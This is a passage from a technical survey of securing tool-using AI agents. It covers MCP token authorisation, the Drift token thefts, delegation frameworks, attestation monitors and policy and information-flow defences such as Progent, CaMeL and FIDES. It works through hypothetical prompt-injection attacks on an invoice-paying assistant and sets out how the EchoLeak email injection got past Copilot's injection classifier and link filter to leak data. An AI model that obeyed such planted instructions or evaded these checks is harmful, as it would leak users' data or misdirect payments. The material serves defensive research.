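On 28 July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a new revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with stricter authorisation. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an authorisation server issues tokens, the agent's harness obtains and presents them, and the MCP server checks them.

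MCP makes authorisation optional, so a server that accepts anyone can still comply with it. Its OAuth rules cover only servers that the harness reaches over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from the settings on that machine.

Where a server does support authorisation, the main requirements are these:

- When the harness requests a token, it must name the MCP server that the token is for.
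- The server must check the token on every request and reject any token meant for another server.
- The server must not pass the harness's token on to another service. A payment server that contacts a bank needs a separate token from the bank's authorisation server.

These rules stop an attacker from taking a token for a minor tool and using it at the payment server. They give less protection if the payment server's own tokens are stolen. The Model Context Protocol specification uses bearer tokens, which a thief can use at the intended server until they expire. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't require them.

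One rule conflicts with the idea of shrinking authority. If a token lacks a permission that the agent needs, the server can reply with a list of the missing permissions. The harness should then request a new token with both the old and new permissions, so that it keeps the access it still needs. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, defends this because long tasks may need more privileges as new information comes in. For the accounts assistant, though, that information could be a hostile email. If the authorisation server granted the extra permissions without asking the manager, it would let the email expand the assistant's authority.

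Tabata also notes that the July revision adds no fundamentally new concepts. Its six changes to authorisation mostly clarify how established OAuth practices apply to agents. For example, if a reply includes the identity of the authorisation server that sent it, the harness must check that identity.

Live MCP servers often fall short of the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 such servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

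### The Drift token thefts

Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website and passes sales leads to its staff. Many customers of Salesloft, which owned Drift, had connected the agent to their Salesforce databases through OAuth. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these databases, in a campaign that affected more than 700 organisations. Google's threat-intelligence team dated the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August and found that the thieves had searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

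The thieves had tokens for an application that the customers had approved, so they didn't need to trick the chat agent's model. Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate to the server.

Tying the tokens to keys would probably have helped most, as long as the thieves couldn't also copy the keys. Narrower scopes would have reduced the losses, since a chat agent that records sales leads shouldn't need to export a whole customer database. An audience limit would have made no difference at Salesforce, because the tokens were meant for Salesforce.

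Short expiry times for access tokens help less than they seem to, because a thief may also take the refresh token that applications often hold to obtain new ones. MCP requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for applications that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a user's desktop. If a thief and the real application then both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the theft and cancel access.

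### What agent frameworks leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi examine whether common software for building agents supports this kind of delegation. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. From this they derive eight requirements. An agent's authority should be traceable to a person and should narrow at each delegation. Tokens should be short-lived and tied to their holder. The system should replace keys automatically, cancel authority promptly, keep a log that shows any tampering, and make its decisions outside the model.

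Three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, meet none of these requirements by default. None is presented as an authorisation system, and all three leave authorisation to the developer. MCP does better because it supports short-lived tokens and checks them outside the model, but it has no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. It is less clear how well MCP handles replacing keys, cancelling authority and logging, because two of Dantuluri and Sundi's tables conflict on these points.

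They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. They cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that supports the result for LangGraph. The audit found that, by default, LangGraph and two other toolkits did not check the actual values in each tool call.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that combines the token service and the gateway in about 160 lines of code. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when using a shared bearer token.

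The figure of 1.5 mostly reflects how small the delegated tasks were, and random forgeries are a weak test of a standard signature method. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's certificate. This result is more useful because it shows that tying tokens to keys is only as secure as the process that issues the certificates. Dantuluri and Sundi did not test the broker with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

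### A valid token from a hijacked agent

A valid token shows that the token service granted certain permissions, and proof that the agent holds a key shows that the right agent is using them, but neither shows that the agent is following its user's instructions.

Attack A fails because neither token in the payment example gives access to the customer list. If the assistant had logged in as the manager, the attack might have succeeded.

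Whether Attack B succeeds depends on where the token service gets the supplier's account number. If the assistant copies the number from the false invoice into its request for a payment token, the token service will sign a permission to pay the thief. Every later check will confirm that the payment matches the token. The token service should therefore take the number from the supplier's record, not from the assistant.

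Tokens don't expose attack C, because the company's own agents are genuine and their permissions are valid. The supplier can cancel its stolen key once it discovers the theft, but until then the false invoice will pass every check on identity and delegation.

### Evidence about code and behaviour

A key also reveals little about whether someone has altered the program that uses it. Attestation provides evidence about the program itself. In a common form, a security chip computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs the fingerprint together with a random number that the verifier has just sent. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

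This would let a payment server refuse an assistant whose harness an intruder had modified. It wouldn't detect prompt injection, because a planted instruction changes the text the model reads but not the program. The company may also be unable to check the model this way if an outside provider runs it.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to what an agent does. Its system, AEGIS, is for agents on shared supercomputers. Each agent has a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that its task requires. A probe in the operating system records the agent's actions, and a collector sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares these reports with the profile and looks for suspicious patterns across agents. It can have an agent slowed, suspended or shut down.

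Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack against AEGIS, three times each, and it detected all twelve. Detection typically took half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting period. By then the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. On recorded versions of the same attacks, three conventional defences each caught two of the four, and another caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in a small sample of 42 legitimate actions.

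The paper's title is overstated. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when the component that searches for known attack patterns was off, as it is by default. AEGIS also acts only after an agent has broken a rule, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A few hundred bytes is enough to leak several passwords, and half a second may be enough to send a payment. AEGIS would probably also miss attack B, as identity checks and network rules do.

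### When one agent in the chain is in doubt

Suppose the assistant delegates a payment, and just afterwards a monitor reports that the assistant is behaving strangely. The payment agent's token is still valid for up to five minutes, and the payment agent has done nothing unusual. A system that checks only the payment agent would let the payment through.

Khan and Syed address this case by separating the authority an agent received, D, from the authority it may use at a given time, E(t). Reports about other agents in the chain can reduce E(t), and nothing can raise it above D:

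E(t) ⊆ D

In their main example, an agent has permission to read and write a resource, but an agent earlier in the chain then shows signs of compromise. Under the example's rules, the decision point allows reading but refuses writing. It also refuses writing if a required status report is missing or out of date. For the accounts assistant, similar rules might let the payment agent look up a past payment but not make a new one.

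If the payment agent reads something malicious, the decision point also reconsiders what the assistant, which is earlier in the chain, may do on the same task. It can restrict that branch of the work to a short list of harmless operations, which Khan and Syed call jail mode. The assistant's unrelated tasks continue.

Khan and Syed argue that their rules have certain properties, but they report no measurements. The rules depend on another system to detect the trouble, and they can't reverse a payment that has already gone through. A company would also have to decide which warnings should restrict which operations. If it set the rules too broadly, an attacker could stop the month's payments with one suspicious email.

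### The state of the standards

Many of the parts needed to prove an agent's identity and authority already exist, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines them for chains of agents. Such a standard would define a token that carries narrower permissions at each delegation, is tied to the next agent's key, expires soon and is checked outside the model.

Some of the underlying documents are also unfinished. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP's authorisation rules depend, is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Another IETF draft, HDP, uses a chain of signatures to record which person an agent's authority came from. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a competing protocol, argues that HDP does not ensure that authority keeps narrowing across the stages of an agent system.

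The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is working on the problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation on 5 February 2026. The paper proposes a project and doesn't set a standard. For now, a company that wants narrowing delegation has to assemble much of it itself, and other companies' agents may not be able to use the resulting tokens.

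## How can an agent's permissions be narrowed to the task in hand?

A token can carry a narrow scope from one agent to the next, but someone first has to decide the scope. For the accounts assistant, that means turning "pay this month's supplier invoices" into rules that software can check. The rules have to allow twenty payments whose amounts the manager never mentioned and block whatever an attacker might want.

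### Five places to cut

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines least privilege at five levels. The examples here apply those levels to the accounts assistant.

| Level | Question | For the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools can the model see? | Mail search, mail reading and payment, but no customer database |
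| Invocation | Does the current step need this tool? | No payment until the assistant has opened an invoice |
| Arguments | Which values may the call contain? | An amount up to £5,000 and an account on the supplier record |
| Data | How much does the tool return? | The invoice, without unrelated personal details |
| Delegation | What does a sub-agent inherit? | One payment, with no access to the mailbox |

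The bluntest way to narrow an agent's permissions is to hide tools from the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that a planted instruction or a faulty plan can trigger any high-risk tool the model can see. It proposes hiding such a tool until the system has trusted evidence of authorisation, even if the tool would help with the task. The harness must also refuse calls to hidden tools, since the model can still output a hidden tool's name if it has read it in an email.

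Showing the model every tool is simpler than restricting its access, but it relies on the model to choose the least powerful tool that works. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often picked a more powerful tool than they needed, and did so more often after a temporary failure.

An assistant that makes payments needs the payment tool, so the most important limits are on the tool's arguments, such as the amount and recipient. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that an ordinary OAuth scope can permit transfers but can't express "transfer $100 to Bob". A spending cap only partly solves this, because an agent asked to pay $100 could still pay $499 under a $500 cap.

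Limits on single tools also don't control what an agent can learn by combining them. Surapani and colleagues note that a personal assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may work out a relationship that none of these reveals alone. Limiting how much data each tool returns reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### A small policy and three attacks

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system with a small language for rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the values in the call. In a simplified version of that language, the company could write this policy for the accounts assistant:

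```
allow   search_mail   when folder == "invoices"
allow   read_mail     when folder == "invoices"
allow   pay           when amount <= 5000
forbid  pay           when amount > 5000, fallback: ask the manager
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

Attack A fails even if the model follows the planted instruction completely, because the policy allows no tool that could read the customer list or send it.

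Attack B gets through, because the invoice's £1,840 is below the limit and the policy doesn't check the account number. The company can close this gap by rewriting the third rule:

```
allow   pay           when amount <= 5000 and account in supplier_accounts
```

If the company fills this list from its supplier record before the assistant opens any email, the gateway refuses the thief's account.

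Attack C still passes if an employee has already added the criminals' account to the supplier record, because a false invoice for an ordinary amount then satisfies every condition.

These rules also apply to each payment separately. Ten payments of £5,000 to one listed account would all pass, because Progent's conditions refer only to the values in the current call. The token service or the payment system would have to keep a running total.

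### How Progent checks a call

Progent sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent produces a call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It selects the rules that name the tool.
2. It puts the rules that forbid calls ahead of those that allow them.
3. It tests the values in the call against each rule in turn, and the first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

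Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, match a text pattern, or combine these tests. Evaluating them doesn't involve a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

When Progent blocks a tool call, it can stop the agent, ask the user to decide, or, by default, return an error message. The message includes the reason and an instruction to continue the user's task in some other way. An accounts assistant blocked from forwarding the customer list could therefore still pay the invoices.

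A company can also set fixed rules for all tasks, which Progent applies first. If these rules forbid payments above £5,000, no task's policy can permit one. But a fixed rule that allows a call also overrides the task's policy, so the company should keep such rules narrow.

### How Progent writes and changes a policy

Writing a policy by hand for every request would take longer than many of the tasks. Progent therefore gives the user's request and the list of tools to a language model, which drafts the first policy before the agent reads any outside text. Shi and colleagues assume that the request can be trusted.

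A user's request often leaves out information needed to set the agent's permissions. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can be narrowed to allow posts to that name only. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger, which the narrowed policy would block.

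Legitimate requests for more permissions and attacks both arrive in text that tools return. In Progent, a model first decides whether the latest tool call might require a new policy, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, a model that sees the result proposes one. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the proposed policy with the current one.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only if

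A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An agent's policy can change without approval only if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change is an expansion. Swapping one permitted account for another is an expansion, because it permits a payment that the old policy would have blocked. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

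*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's results may cause the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver detects any loosening, but whoever approves expansions still has to decide whether to allow it.

Tightening a policy can also go wrong. Suppose the first draft for the accounts assistant allows payments of up to £5,000 to any account. The assistant reads the invoices, including the false one from attack B, and the model proposes restricting payments to the account numbers on them. Because this narrows the policy, Progent applies it without asking anyone, and the policy now lists the thief's account. The company is no worse off than under the first draft, but no safer from this thief. If the model had interpreted the one-sentence request more strictly and drafted a policy that allowed no payments, each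 account number would have needed approval, and the manager could have spotted the false one.

### What Progent's tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which covers ten scenarios with five attack templates. In the main tests, the model GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate depended on how Progent handled changes:

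| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with automatic approval. The agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks with Progent as without it.

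Automatic approval represents a careless user who agrees to everything, so it is a fair worst case. Monotonic confinement cannot explain the fall to 1.0%, because nobody refused an expansion. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the model wrote before any hostile text arrived. This is good evidence for drafting rules early but less evidence about the solver, although refusing every expansion did give a slightly lower attack success rate than approving every one.

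The 0% result depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer would never allow transfers to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address. That would be hard for the manager in attack B, who sees only an unfamiliar account number. Similarly, most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to zero.

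Progent's tests also left out two AgentDojo attacks because they steered the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. The Progent paper doesn't claim to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Attack B is one of these whenever the policy allows payments to any account.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was easy to hijack. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%, a similar proportional reduction from a much lower starting rate. Three attacks aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues also found that Progent remained effective in a small independent test (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 2026).

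### Who turns a request into rules?

Each of these systems must turn a loose request into exact rules without letting an attacker influence them. The rules are safest when written before the agent reads untrusted text, but that is also when their author knows least about what the task will require.

#### Rules written by hand

In the tests for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), people listed the actions and resources permitted for each task. The model could not write or extend the list, and the service compared every call with it before acting. All eight planned checks on key-bound tokens gave the right result, including one where the agent tried an action outside its permissions. These checks show that the enforcement works, but not that people can write a good list for a request they have never seen.

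Fixed permission rules work badly when an agent's tasks vary. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, gave an agent 20 office tasks involving files and email. The agent completed none of them under a strict policy that blocked every change to files or email. A looser policy that blocked only deletion let it complete 12.2 on average but failed to stop an inappropriate action.

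The accounts assistant's permissions are easier to narrow, since the company pays invoices every month and can reuse the same rules. The rules still need care, because *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that people make mistakes in such rules even with Progent's checking tools.

#### Rules drafted from trusted context

Tsai and Bagdasarian propose Conseca, in which a model writes a new policy for each request and is given only information that the developer has chosen to trust. In their prototype, this included email addresses, user names, the date, and file and folder names, but not the contents of emails. The agent can read everything, but ordinary software checks its tool calls against the policy.

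In one example, a user called Alice asked the agent to answer urgent work emails. Conseca's policy let the agent send messages only in Alice's name, to addresses at her workplace, with the word "urgent" in the subject. It forbade deleting emails. Each rule came with a reason in plain language, so that a person could check whether the rule matched its purpose.

With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 without a policy. The security test used a single planted email, which told the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

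One email is weak evidence, and the exception shows where the method struggles. When a user asks an agent to follow instructions in the mailbox, a model that can't see the mailbox can't predict which actions will be needed. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit and also warn that trusted context may carry an attack, since even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction.

The supplier record would be useful trusted context for the accounts assistant. A model could copy the approved account numbers from it into the policy before the assistant opened the mailbox. This would stop attack B, but the model would still have to guess a limit for the amounts.

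#### Permissions derived from the request

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, aims to permit exactly the calls that a request implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account. The payment would be authorised like this:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't change it, and the agent sends it to both banks.
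2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then works out which call that bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record that also shows which call produced the number.
4. The agent sends Chase a transfer call together with Citi's record. Chase checks the signature and does the division. It accepts $300 to Citi, but it asks the user about $301 or about any other recipient.

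Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that went beyond those tasks. Some of these calls changed an amount or a recipient, while others used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634, meaning it referred them to the user. All 100 tasks ran without a question to the user when the requests were worded precisely. With the original wording, 71 did, and the other 29 prompted a question because the request was vague or pointed to information elsewhere.

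The perfect score therefore assumes someone has already made the request precise. For example, the researchers added the new amount to a request to update a rent payment. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which is reasonable for research, but a company has to solve both.

Given the request "Pay this month's supplier invoices", PAuth would ask the manager about every payment, because the amounts are in emails and PAuth treats any value that a model must extract from text as unpredictable. The assistant could instead fill in the amounts and account numbers first and ask the manager to sign the completed request, but in attack B the manager would then sign a request containing the thief's account number. It would be better for the supplier database to provide signed account numbers, so that the manager only has to confirm the amounts.

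#### Filtering tools step by step

AgenTRIM narrows permissions while the agent works. According to Surapani and colleagues, it reconstructs and verifies the tools' interfaces before the agent starts, then filters the available tools and checks calls against the current state of the task at each step. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, but Surapani and colleagues report no figures.

This approach doesn't need a complete plan in advance, and it could keep the payment tool out of reach while the assistant searches the mailbox. But the tool has to be available when the assistant needs to pay an invoice, and filtering alone can't distinguish a supplier's account from a thief's. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler filter, in which a model picked the tools once at the start. They found that the filter let through more attacks and did more harm to the agent's ordinary work, because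 it could only allow or remove a whole tool.

The published results can't be used to rank the four approaches, because they measure different things on different tasks. For a monthly payment run, hand-written rules and a list of accounts taken from the company's own records look like the best choice. An assistant that gets a new kind of request every hour needs a model to draft its rules, and its owner has to accept some bad drafts.

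### When a call should go to a person

A rule can also send a call to a person for approval, as the fourth line of the accounts assistant's policy does. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) recommends human approval for high-risk operations and automatic rules for the rest. Surapani and colleagues count payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions as high-risk. They also say that a low risk score should never override a rule that forbids a call.

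People can approve an agent's actions at different times. Conseca can show the user the whole policy before work begins, and PAuth relies on the user to review the request before signing it. One decision then covers many calls, but the manager makes it before seeing all the invoices. Progent can ask for approval when an update expands the policy, as 6% of policy updates did on AgentDojo. At the latest stage, the manager approves a single payment, knowing the amount and the account.

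Sharma and colleagues argue against asking users to approve every call, because users can't realistically check the technical details of each one and will switch on automatic approval. Of the accounts assistant's forty-one calls, twenty-one only search or read the mailbox, and fixed rules can handle those. If the company also allows small payments to established accounts without approval, the manager is asked only about large payments and payments to unfamiliar accounts.

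A question such as "Allow this action?" gives the manager almost nothing to judge. Surapani and colleagues want the request for approval to show the operation, its destination and values, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced it and the authority behind it. The person should be able to approve it once, edit it, narrow the permission or refuse. For attack B, a useful screen would show:

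- a payment of £1,840 to the paper supplier, with the full account number;
- the different account number on the supplier's record, with the mismatch clearly marked;
- the email that supplied the new number, with its sender and date;
- the task that the manager gave the assistant, and the payment limit.

The gateway should build this screen from the call and the company's records, because a hijacked assistant could leave the mismatch out of a summary it wrote itself. The approval should apply only to that exact call, so that the assistant can't change the account afterwards.

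If the criminals in attack C have already put their account on the record, the two numbers match and the same screen looks reassuring. The manager would also need to see when the account last changed, who confirmed it and how, and any matching order and delivery.

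## How can untrusted data be kept from steering an agent's actions?

A narrow policy such as Progent's limits what a hijacked agent can do, but the attacker can still choose among the actions the policy allows. Other defences are designed on the assumption that a model may obey hostile text it reads. They let the agent read any incoming text, but a component that hasn't read that text chooses the actions.

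### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, set out the basic design. Willison is the programmer who gave prompt injection its name, and LLM stands for large language model. The dual-model pattern has three parts:

- The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. It never sees text from outside.
- The quarantined model reads the outside text. It has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment.
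- The controller is an ordinary program. It runs the tools, stores outside text under names such as VAR1, and passes only the names to the privileged model.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports only that the summary exists. The privileged model then sends a command to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller displays the summary on the screen. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that can call tools.

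Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is exactly one item on the list and pass it to the privileged model. He calls his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

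Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the pattern. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

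Control flow is which steps run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the values that pass between the steps. The dual-model pattern protects control flow, so it stops attack A, the instruction to forward the customer list. It doesn't stop attack B, the false account number, because that attack works entirely through data flow.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, who had earlier built the AgentDojo benchmark, designed CaMeL at Google DeepMind to protect data flow as well. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability in CaMeL is a tag on a value, and according to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it records where the value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). CaMeL handles a request like this:

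1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task, before anything has fetched outside text. It writes in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already know well.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. Where the program needs a value from a piece of text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
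4. The interpreter tags every value and carries the tags along, so a value worked out from an email keeps the email among its sources.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that takes the tool, the values and their tags, and returns a yes or a no with a reason. The system can turn a no into a question for the user.

For the request to pay this month's supplier invoices, the privileged model might write:

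```
1  results = search_mail(folder="invoices")
2  for item in results:
3      email = read_mail(item)
4      invoice = ask_quarantined("Find supplier, account and amount", email)
5      pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

Suppose the company's policy allows a payment only if the account number comes from a trusted source. The two attacks then run as follows.

| Line | Attack A: an order to forward the customer list | Attack B: a false account number |
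|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The search returns the hostile email among the invoices, and the loop reaches it. | The search returns the altered invoice, and the loop reaches it. |
| 3 | The interpreter stores the email and tags an outside sender as its source. | The same. |
| 4 | The quarantined model reads the order and may try to obey it. It has no tools, and it can return only a supplier, an account number and an amount. | The quarantined model does its job properly and extracts the thief's account number. The interpreter tags the number with the email as its source. |
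| 5 | No line of the program opens the customer list or sends mail. The attacker can at most supply false payment details, which the policy then checks. | The policy finds that the account number came from an email. It refuses the payment or asks the manager. |

Attack A fails even if the attacker controls the quarantined model completely. Attack B fails because of the policy, but the policy also stops every honest payment, since the genuine suppliers put their account numbers in emails too. The manager would get twenty questions. A better program takes the number from the company's own record:

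```
5      account = supplier_record(invoice.supplier)
6      pay(account, invoice.amount)
```

The thief's number no longer reaches the payment tool, so the money goes to the real supplier. The email still determines which supplier gets paid and how much, so the company has to decide how much of that influence to accept. It might, for example, allow payments of up to £5,000 to any supplier on record. Line 4 also protects the other payments by giving the quarantined model one email at a time. If it passed all twenty together, one hostile email could change the details of every payment.

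Someone has to write and update these policies, which the CaMeL paper admits is a burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he struggles with such policies himself.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before any of it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a map of its possible paths and tests each path against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. One of their rules reads

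AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

This rule requires that, on every path, a transfer's recipient and amount be free of outside influence. It would reject both programs above because the amounts come from invoices, so the accounts assistant would need a looser rule. If a program fails, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model the path that broke the rule and prompts it to repair the program. Finding the fault at this stage is much better than finding it after eleven of twenty payments have gone out. The rules can also cover things that must eventually happen, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. CaMeL's own policies can't naturally express such requirements because they apply to a single call. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so it may reject some safe programs.

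### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Unlike CaMeL, which fixes a program at the start, FIDES keeps the usual loop in which the model picks one action at a time. It protects the agent with information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels along as programs use the data, and checks them before anything important happens.

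A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality part can simply be "public" or "secret", but a more useful version lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter of each part:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i₁ ⊔ i₂ is T only if both pieces are T, and R₁ ∩ R₂ contains the people who may read both. Suppose the assistant drafts a message from the paper supplier's invoice and an internal note about that supplier's credit terms. The manager and the supplier may read the invoice, which is untrusted. The manager and a clerk may read the note, which is trusted. The draft's label is

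(U, {manager, supplier}) ⊔ (T, {manager, clerk}) = (U, {manager})

FIDES can apply two checks before a tool call. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the call and all its arguments must be trusted:

i(call) ⊔ i(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ i(aₙ) = T

For a call that sends data with permitted readers S to an audience R, everyone in the audience must be a permitted reader:

R ⊆ S

The confidentiality check therefore allows the assistant to send the draft to the manager but not to the supplier, who isn't in {manager}. It also blocks Attack A, because the thief isn't a permitted reader of the customer list.

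Once a simple agent with these labels opened an email, everything the model produced afterwards would be untrusted, and the first check would refuse every payment. FIDES avoids this with Willison's named variables. It compares the label of each tool result with the label of the model's current context and hides in variables only the parts that would make the context's label stricter. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the dual-model pattern keeps the planner's context clean in both CaMeL and FIDES, so the rules can allow more later calls. The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it and accept the stricter label from then on.

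In attack B, the planner would choose the payment tool without seeing any email, so the call would be trusted, but the account number would be untrusted. A company could require a trusted account number while accepting an untrusted amount, just as Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient for a message whose text may come from the web. But if the assistant used a supplier name from an email to look up the account number in the supplier record, the combining rule would make that number untrusted too. The company would need an explicit exception for that lookup.

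### EchoLeak

The confidentiality check would have applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that draws on a company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

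An attacker needed to send only one email to steal data through Copilot. When Copilot later drew on that email, the text could make it collect private data and put it into a web address that led to the attacker's server. Willison (2025) describes the data leaving when someone clicks the link, but *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that needed no click and got past two of Microsoft's defences: a classifier that looked for prompt injection and a filter that removed links.

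Requesting a web address that contains data sends that data to whoever runs the server. Under FIDES's rule, the audience R would include the attacker, the permitted readers S would be people inside the company, and R ⊆ S would fail. This check doesn't depend on recognising the email as hostile, which Microsoft's classifier had failed to do.

But FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it might have missed EchoLeak, which sent data out through the agent's answer to its user. They treat that answer as harmless and check only tool calls. They say a company can apply the same policies to answers where that assumption fails, and it fails for any assistant whose answers can contain live links or images. Willison had warned about such links and images in 2023 and advised that assistants link only to approved addresses.

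### What the tests and proofs establish

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. That threat model assumes that the user's request and the outputs of some tools are trustworthy. The guarantee about control flow follows from the design, because the model that writes the program receives no hostile input. However, Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's original paper listed the lack of a formal treatment among its limitations.

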